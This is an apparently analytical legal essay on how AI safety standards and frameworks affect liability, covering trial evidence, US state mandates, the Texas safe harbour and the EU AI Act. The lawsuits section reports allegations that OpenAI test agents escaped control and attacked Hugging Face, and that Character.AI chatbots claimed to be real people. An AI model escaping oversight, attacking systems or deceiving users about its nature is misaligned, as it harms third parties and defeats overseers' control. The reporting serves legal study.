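The rule's future is uncertain even in Pennsylvania. According to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a fourth justice agreed only with the result, because the record was too limited to decide the legal question, and two justices dissented. Dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Chief Justice Todd (2023) objected to making such evidence "categorically inadmissible" when a defendant offers it.

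Most states seem to have the better rule for scaffolds, since an ANSI scaffold standard describes the product itself and meeting it is evidence about that product. Pennsylvania's reasoning is more persuasive for AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes how a firm manages its work, so even a judge who would admit the ANSI evidence could find that the certificate has little to do with whether a chatbot's design is defective. Test results for the model itself are more relevant, whether or not a standard called for them.

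### Punitive damages despite compliance

Following a standard often helps a firm avoid punitive damages, but Fryc lists three cases in which it was not enough. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), a Georgia case about pickup truck fuel tanks, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a baby died when a minivan seat collapsed backwards in a crash. The company knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned customers. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995), a tyre company met industry standards while knowingly endangering people.

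*Moseley* shows that compliance did not rule out punitive damages, but it is weaker authority than it looks. The Georgia appeals court ordered a new trial for other reasons, so GM did not pay that jury's award. In *Flax*, by contrast, the Tennessee Supreme Court restored punitive damages.

In all three cases the company knew of the danger. This matters for AI firms because a firm that follows the AI RMF properly records its product's known limits and the risks that remain after testing. A scaffold maker can meet an ANSI standard without producing any such record. The AI firm's record is good evidence of care if the firm acted on what it found, but if it did not, the record is evidence that it went ahead despite knowing the risks.

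### Presenting the file at trial

If the firm behind the health assistant goes to trial in a state that admits compliance evidence, its lawyers must first choose which documents to present. The useful ones are the AI policy in force when the model was released, the risk assessment, the test plan with its raw results, the approval to release, and the log of complaints and fixes. A certificate or a summary for customers adds little by itself. The woman's lawyers can demand the same documents before trial, along with drafts, internal messages and tests that the firm would prefer to leave out. The firm can withhold confidential legal advice, but it usually cannot rely on one part of a privileged report and withhold the rest.

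The documents must then satisfy the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Firms usually rely on the exception for business records. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee or other qualified person has to show that someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the events, and that the firm kept such records routinely. A risk assessment that the firm wrote after the injury will probably not qualify. The claimant, by contrast, generally needs no exception to use the firm's own statements against it, including what employees wrote about their work.

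Next, an employee who ran the tests can say what the firm did, and an expert then explains what the standard calls for and compares the firm's conduct with it. The manufacturer in *Sullivan* planned to use both kinds of witness. The claimant will normally have her own expert, who may accept every fact in the file and still say that the file falls short of Measure 2.3, the part of the AI RMF on testing in conditions similar to real use.

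The hardest step is to connect the standard to the risk that caused the injury, and an expert can easily miss that connection. Knox, for example, reported that the scaffold's pins were reasonably safe for holding "a properly seated platform in position", but Sullivan's complaint was that ordinary use could turn the pins out of position. In the dosing case, pages about privacy, bias and misuse show that the firm was careful about other risks. The firm's expert needs to find the entry where the firm identified kidney disease as a danger, the test that covered it, and the change the firm made as a result.

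Suppose the file does contain such a test, with 500 questions from kidney patients and no serious errors. That is much better evidence than a certificate. But a competent opposing expert will point out that 500 clean answers are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 6 per 1,000, which is six times the firm's stated tolerance. The firm would have needed about 3,000 clean answers to support its limit of 1 per 1,000.

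Finally, the jury decides how much weight to give this evidence. The question about federal inspections in *Sullivan* suggests that jurors may care a good deal about official approval and may overestimate how much of it there was. Experiments with mock jurors have tested how people respond when a firm shows that it weighed risks against costs.

### How the file can help the claimant

A risk assessment can prove that the firm knew of a danger. Suppose only 100 of the firm's original 10,000 test questions came from kidney patients, and three of the six serious errors were among those 100. The overall rate of 0.6 per 1,000 is within the firm's tolerance, but the rate for kidney patients is 30 per 1,000. If a tester reported this and a manager approved the release anyway, the woman has much of the evidence she needs to prove negligence and possibly to win punitive damages. If nobody checked the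 rate for kidney patients, she can argue that the firm should have known it, because the figures were in its own spreadsheet.

A firm's failure to follow its own policy can help to prove breach. If the policy calls for a doctor to review every dosing test and nobody did, a jury can see the problem without an expert. Courts commonly admit such a failure as evidence of carelessness but do not treat the policy itself as the legal standard, since that would penalise a firm for aiming higher than the law required. Because the failure can still be used against the firm, lawyers have a reason to advise clients to promise little and to write policies loosely.

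A firm that publishes safety promises also risks a deception claim, which the state may be able to win by showing that a statement was misleading, without showing that the product was defective. Ambiguous wording can protect the firm by making a promise harder to enforce, but it also makes the document poor evidence of care if the firm needs it as a defence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in early 2026 that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without safeguards that the company's published safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

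Kierans and colleagues argue that responsible developers are better off keeping detailed records. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that good governance records can significantly reduce liability. That conclusion is informed opinion about a different industry, and the research does not compare verdicts. It is still probably right for a firm that acts on what it records. A firm without records has little to show a jury, and its employees' messages will be disclosed in litigation anyway. Federal courts also generally do not let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove that the firm was negligent, though the firm's own analysis of what went wrong may not get the same protection.

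### AI lawsuits up to December 2026

So far claimants have made more use of AI firms' safety records than the firms have. An early test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but excluded claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

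The defendants also argued that they had owed the boy no duty of care. The judge found that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that they knew the app's risks, and reasoned that they had created a foreseeable danger that they could control by releasing it. The passages she cited include concerns that Google employees had raised about an earlier chatbot by the same founders, which Google had declined to release on safety grounds. An internal safety review thus helped to establish a duty, though only on the basis of allegations.

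Two other claims that bear on the choice between mandates and safe harbours also survived, and neither depended on an AI safety standard. One was negligence per se, based on a Florida statute about simulated sexual activity online in front of children under 16. The other was deception, because many of the chatbots generated emphatic statements that they were real people.

When making this ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties later settled, so no jury tested them. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-defect law to AI systems. Goldman is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warning that such early wins may prove to be "false hope" for claimants.

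Later complaints directly challenge the developer's testing. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of GPT-4o safety testing into a week, and quotes warnings from its safety researchers as proof that it knew the product was dangerous. Florida's attorney general makes a similar allegation in a 2026 suit. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state relies on an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, along with claims for negligence and product liability.

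California's November 16, 2026 suit against OpenAI is the clearest attempt to use a firm's documented commitments against it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties and court orders. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The complaint calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

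No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has responded that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The state also complains of missing records, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If OpenAI has a detailed file that shows careful testing, it will have a strong reason to produce it as the case goes on, but the state could then search that file for any departure from policy.

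Suits like these can be expensive even without a final judgment. In a related field, Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that Meta agreed mid-trial to pay states up to $17.1bn. The trial was over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors on its platforms.

### Are AI standards already a de facto requirement?

Fryc argues that judges already rely on documents such as the AI RMF when they decide what reasonable care is, and that these documents are turning into "de facto legal requirements". The cases he cites do not fully support this. All but one concern a school district, a cruise line, a scaffold, vehicles or tyres. The exception is *Garcia*, an AI case, which he cites to show that claimants are suing under product liability law.

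As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 shows reasonable care, or whether ignoring them shows a lack of it. Settlements like the one in *Garcia* delay such a ruling.

Voluntary standards can put legal pressure on firms even without an AI statute. In most states a judge would probably let either side put the AI RMF before a jury in a negligence case, and a firm that had never looked at it would have to explain why. Firms may also adopt it because they expect this, or because they want a better position in settlement talks. But a firm can satisfy a legal requirement, whereas under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury could still find a firm negligent even if it had fully complied with the standard. Kierans and colleagues are therefore more accurate when they refer to "potential legal weight" than when they write that voluntary standards "already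 carry legal force".

The AI RMF may also carry less weight than the standards in the older cases because its provisions are harder for a jury to check. A jury can, for example, compare a photograph with a playground guideline's recommended depth for the surface under a climbing frame.

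## Laws that require a standard or a safety framework

A statute can give a published standard a fixed legal weight, which it lacks in court. Colorado was the first US state to try this with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, but it repealed the law before any firm had to comply.

### Colorado's mandate and its defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to take reasonable care to protect them from discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess the system's effects at least once a year and tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

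Colorado required a deployer's programme to be reasonable in light of the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the system's uses and the data it handled. This was looser than a duty to follow a framework exactly, and a 60-person firm with one hiring tool could presumably have done less than a bank. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need a programme if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Because the act referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, NIST could change what Colorado law required by revising the framework.

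The act gave firms two kinds of protection when the attorney general sued. If a firm had carried out the act's specific duties, the court had to presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A firm that had broken the act had an affirmative defence if it proved that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

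The duty referred to the AI RMF *or* ISO/IEC 42001, but the defence referred to the AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework as the alternative. On a literal reading, a deployer could satisfy the duty by using only one of the two documents but not qualify for the defence.

Suppose the employer's internal review found that its tool was wrongly marking down applicants over 50, and the employer fixed it. If the attorney general sued over the earlier months, the employer could use the defence. If a rejected applicant sued under existing age discrimination law, the defence would not apply, because the act limited it to the attorney general's enforcement actions. The act gave individuals no new right to sue, but it left their existing claims intact. Colorado's safe harbour therefore protected firms only from penalties the act itself created. Unlike the full safe harbour in the economic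 example, it made the mandate less strict without taking anything from victims.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI act but objected to its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Two attempts to reform it failed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators could agree only to postpone its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

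In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. The court blocked enforcement on April 27. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls this a temporary restraining order, but the court was granting a joint request from xAI and the attorney general, not ruling that the act was unconstitutional. The order also covered any replacement passed in the same session, so the suit could delay the new law too.

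Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But a working group that Polis set up in October 2025 had spent months on the proposal, which the legislature adopted almost word for word.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessments, the presumption and the defence. Instead, an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the tool influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and applicants can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce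 these duties, usually after giving the firm 60 days to cure a violation. Complying with the act is no defence under any other law.

Supporters of the repeal argued that the old act was vague and expensive. Shook, Hardy & Bacon contrast its "papering defenses" with the new act's bright-line rules, and think losing the affirmative defence matters less than it appears to. That seems right, because a firm can easily tell whether it sent a notice, and the cure period provides some of the protection the defence did without requiring the firm to follow any framework.

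The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the repeal removed "many important safety and testing requirements", exempted many of the likely users of these tools and left individuals unable to enforce the law. Industry and advocacy groups were among both the bill's supporters and those seeking changes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that the state's technology association and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified in support at a Senate hearing. Consumer Reports, union representatives and the Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

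The critics' best point is that an applicant learns from a notice that software helped reject her, but the notice does not make anyone check whether the software is biased. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that firms will probably keep using governance frameworks anyway. The new act divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift the cost of one firm's own discrimination to the other. Each firm therefore has a reason to test its system and keep the results. The notices could also lead to more lawsuits by revealing that an AI system was involved, but a single applicant rarely sees how other applicants fared, so the pressure from lawsuits may be weak.

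The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows whether combining a mandate with a defence would have reduced discrimination or how many firms would have qualified for the defence.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three other states have passed mandates that apply only to frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500m. The table covers these higher-revenue developers.

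| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1m per violation | No new right to sue |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for later violations | No new right to sue |
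| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; from January 2028, a framework and a yearly independent audit | Attorney general, with a state agency handling registration | $1m, then $3m for later violations | No new right to sue; existing remedies remain |

The California law is weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and set penalties of up to 30% of computing costs, according to Wharton's *SB 53*. New York's legislature also weakened its bill. The original set penalties of $10m and $30m, which later amendments cut to the $1m and $3m reported in AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The amended law requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.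 Davis Polk notes that New York divides enforcement between the attorney general and the new office.

None of these laws requires a developer to follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The digest of SB 53 on Plural Policy refers to a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards. The firm chooses which standards to use and how far to follow them. This is a looser duty than the one Wharton describes, which is to outline the developer's alignment with such standards.

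The mandate becomes stricter once the firm has published its framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty, so the state enforces a standard that the firm wrote. If one developer promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons and another promises to test "where appropriate", the state can hold the first to much more than the second. This gives firms another reason to prefer vague wording. Publication partly counteracts that, because outsiders can compare the promises, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

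Illinois also requires an annual audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a shift away from self-reported compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the act's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit can reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the promised tests were good enough.

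The reports may also matter in lawsuits. The Illinois act creates no private right of action, but it preserves existing rights and remedies. It exempts the state's unredacted copy from public records requests, but has no rule that keeps the report out of court. A claimant could therefore try to use a reported departure as evidence of negligence. This would combine regulation with liability, as Shavell's model supports, but only for harms the act is meant to prevent.

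Those harms are rare and extreme. In Illinois a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The AI health assistant could give hundreds of patients the wrong dose each month without meeting this definition. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026) notes that bad medical advice and insurance denials also fall outside it, and that their victims have to rely on existing law.

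The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1m fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer in the top tier. If the tests in its framework cost $10m, a firm that cared only about the fine would skip them, unless the attorney general could treat each missing test as a separate violation. Reputation, whistleblowers and the risk of a court case probably put more pressure on firms than the fines do.

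The low cost may explain why some large developers accept these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard built through the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an "emerging patchwork". The frontier laws, taken alone, are closer to a national standard in practice than to a patchwork.

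Illinois also lets a developer comply by following any federal law or guidance document that the state designates as equivalent, but only if that law or document includes independent audits. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would accept an agreement to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice.

### Montana and the proposals in Congress

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act of 2025, mostly limits regulation, but it contains a much narrower mandate. The deployer of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Because the policy only has to "consider" a framework, a deployer can easily comply without changing its practices. The requirement resembles Colorado's old programme, but Montana's act has no defence for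 firms that comply, no audit and no penalty of its own.

Two proposals in Congress go much further than any state law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would effectively be a licence, and it would avoid relying on fines that a firm cannot pay or can easily afford. The regulator would need to judge models quickly and well, because wrongly refusing approval would keep a useful product from everyone.

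The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It combines a mandate with more liability, whereas a safe harbour reduces liability. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill is law, and neither would override stronger state laws.

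### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates the legal duty from the technical standard. An AI tool that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so the firm that develops it must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. The Act does not specify an appropriate error rate or how to measure it.

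The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that specify how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to list each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, though a regulator can still show that the tool doesn't meet them or that the standard is inadequate. The developer can also demonstrate compliance without using the standard, but it must then justify its own method.

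For a hiring tool, the developer normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the developer has applied harmonised standards, so applying them can save a firm money and reduce uncertainty. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A company with turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m.

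An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a firm the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. That standard helps an organisation manage AI to meet its own objectives, while the Act concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC have therefore been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act.

The EU AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, but it does not give them the full presumption of conformity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter,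 and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means how it does so. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

### Late standards and the new timetable

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by late 2026. The rules for hiring tools and similar systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, so developers risked having to meet binding requirements with no agreed way to do so.

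In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply only once the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. The resulting political agreement of May 2026 delayed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Goodwin cites the agreement as one of the pressures behind Colorado's repeal.

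Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the lack of standards still delayed the mandate. A legislature that relies on standards bodies for the details also depends on their schedule. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards are not ready, but officials would then need the technical expertise they had hoped the standards bodies would provide.

### Compliance and breach under EU product liability law

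Regulators enforce the AI Act, while injured people can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that firms place on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts have not settled whether it is one.

If the woman with kidney disease had used the health assistant in France, she would have to prove that it was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the firm was careless. The court would have to presume a defect if she showed that the assistant broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, if the firm failed to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the assistant obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The firm could try to rebut the presumption.

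Compliance helps the firm much less, as in American common law. The court considers safety requirements when it decides whether a product is defective, but it can still find a product defective if the firm met them. The directive exempts a firm from liability if the defect is *due to* compliance with legal requirements, meaning the law forced the firm to build the product that way. A firm that follows a voluntary standard will rarely be in that position. Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict it. The test is what anyone could have known, so the firm's own records would not be enough. A firm would find it hard to excuse a missing test on kidney patients with this defence.

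The EU presumption of conformity protects a developer against the regulator, but it is not a safe harbour from lawsuits by victims.

The delay to the AI Act also affects these lawsuits. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to it from August 2028. Until then, the woman would need to rely on a breach of medical device law or another safety rule instead.

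The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's proven fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault still depend on the law of each member state.

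### The case for a mandate

The main advantage of a mandate is that it reaches firms that would not volunteer. A safe harbour attracts only firms that expect to be sued and have something to lose, so it would not attract the $10m firm in the economic example. Governor JB Pritzker made a similar political argument when he signed the Illinois act, warning against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability at the public's expense, Capitol News Illinois reported.

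A mandate also works without relying on victims to sue. An applicant rejected by a biased tool may never discover the bias, and a developer may be unable to pay for the harm after a catastrophe. Wharton reports that, for this reason, many people in AI governance think catastrophic risk needs prevention. Incident reports and audits can also warn the state about a problem in time to fix it.

In practice, these laws cover fewer firms than the argument suggests. Colorado's 2024 act excused many small deployers from its risk programme, and the frontier laws apply their heaviest duties to only a few companies. Enforcement can also be limited. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, SB 26-189 gives Colorado's Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Other staff can help, but the state will not inspect many hiring tools on that budget. Illinois has a more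 promising arrangement, in which large developers pay the costs of administering its act.

### Objections and replies

Critics often object that mandates punish firms for breaking vague rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Supporters can answer that negligence law is even vaguer, and that a regulator can clarify a statute before anyone is hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's new office can make rules.

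A vague standard is also a problem for a safe harbour, because the firm has to prove that it complied. But an unfinished standard does more damage to a mandate than to a safe harbour. Until the standard exists, no firm can claim the safe harbour's protection, and ordinary liability continues. Under a mandate, the legislature must either enforce unclear duties or, as the EU did, postpone them.

Critics also object to the cost of compliance. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4%, excluding human oversight and any outside assessment. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many products as a large company can. Thresholds and simpler rules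 for small firms solve this problem only when the product is low-risk, and a small firm's product may be high-risk, such as a hiring tool that screens a million people.

A mandate can also keep firms using old practices, and in the economic example an outdated mandate was worse than no law. The frontier laws avoid this by letting developers write their own frameworks and, in Illinois, requiring a review every year, but this also lets developers keep their duties modest. Legislatures have not yet written a rule that is both specific enough to enforce strictly and flexible enough to stay current, although the EU makes a sensible attempt by fixing the goals and allowing the standards to be replaced.

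Relying on standards also raises a worry about who writes the law, because CEN, CENELEC and ISO are private bodies. Industry experts do much of their technical work, and many of their standards cost money to read. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it ruled that the public interest required access to the standards in dispute. The EU can reply that elected institutions set the binding requirements and the Commission can refuse to list a bad standard. Colorado's 2024 act had less protection, because it automatically adopted the latest version of the AI RMF. Some state courts treat the automatic adoption of an outside body's future rules as an unlawful delegation of legislative power. A legislature can reduce that risk by naming a dated version, but it must then amend the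 law to adopt a newer one.

American mandates also face a First Amendment objection, because a law that makes a firm publish its views on risk compels it to speak. xAI relied partly on the First Amendment in its challenge to the Colorado act. A safe harbour is less open to this objection because a firm can decline it. States that want to avoid a constitutional challenge may therefore prefer to offer a safe harbour, as Texas has done.

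## Laws and bills that offer a defence for following a named framework

Texas passed its safe harbour in June 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Legislators in Illinois, Maryland, Vermont, Washington and Congress have proposed others, some far more generous, but none appears to have become law.

### The Texas defence, clause by clause

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) prohibits a short list of deliberate wrongs. A firm may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to get people to harm themselves or others, or to discriminate unlawfully. Worse results for one group do not alone prove intent to discriminate. Colorado's original act, by contrast, required reasonable care to prevent unintended discrimination.

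Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas act, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with daily penalties if the violation continues.

The defence in the enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* covers a firm only if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review, so following NIST's guidance is not enough by itself. The firm needs to follow a framework only if it relies on the internal review.

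Suppose a manager at a property company sets its tenant-screening tool to reject applicants of one religion. If the company discovers this through an internal review, it has a defence only if it substantially complied with a framework. If it learns of the problem from its testers or from a rejected applicant's complaint, it has a defence even if it followed no framework. Following a framework, even perfectly, is not a defence if nobody at the company notices the problem.

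The Texas act names the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF, "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The AI RMF itself almost certainly qualifies, and ISO/IEC 42001 probably does. Colorado's former defence required any substitute to be equivalent to the named documents, but Texas has no such test, so a trade association could write an undemanding framework and argue that it is recognised.

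The act does not define "substantially complies". Courts often take the phrase to mean meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. That test is hard to apply to NIST's guidance because firms can choose which of its suggestions to follow. A firm would do best to keep a dated file showing which suggestions it adopted, why it left out the others and how its internal review worked.

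The act also does not specify who must prove that the defence applies. Courts usually expect a defendant who relies on an exception to prove it, so a firm should be ready to show both that it complied and that its review found the violation. A separate clause creates a presumption that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework. But none of the act's prohibitions depends on carelessness, so it is hard to see what the presumption achieves.

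Colorado's defence required the firm to fix the problem, but the Texas defence mentions only discovering it. Read literally, the Texas defence would protect a property company that found the discriminatory setting and left it on, though a judge might well refuse to read it that way.

The defence is probably worth little. A firm that fixes a violation within the 60 days never faces a suit, so the defence matters mainly when a violation is incurable or the firm misses the deadline. A merely careless firm does not need the defence, because carelessness alone does not violate the act. Based on the European Commission's supporting study, a new quality management system costs at least as much as the maximum Texas penalty for one incurable violation, so few firms would build one for this protection alone. Good records may be more useful earlier, because the attorney general can respond to a complaint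 by demanding a description of the AI system's purpose, data, known limitations and monitoring.

The defence applies only to actions brought by the attorney general. If the woman with kidney disease lived in Texas, she could still sue the maker of the health assistant for negligence or over a defective product. The firm could use its file as evidence, but the file would not give it a defence. The firm might point to a clause saying that the chapter provides no basis for a private suit over a violation of the chapter "or any other law". The clause is most naturally read to mean that the act creates no new private claims, and it probably also stops claimants from using a breach of the act to prove negligence. It would be hard to read the clause as abolishing existing claims. The legislature left that subject for later and asked a new advisory council to make recommendations on the state's product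 liability statute.

### Illinois SB 3444 and immunity for catastrophes

In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered a bill with much stronger protection, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

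A developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met two conditions:

- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a transparency report, summarising its test results and its response to the risks it found, when it released the model.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. It did not have to set any particular threshold, and the developer only had to illustrate what it "may" do if a model crossed one. Because the first condition covered conduct before release, a developer that later abandoned its promised monitoring could have kept the immunity unless a court found it reckless. The developer could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had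 already evaluated.

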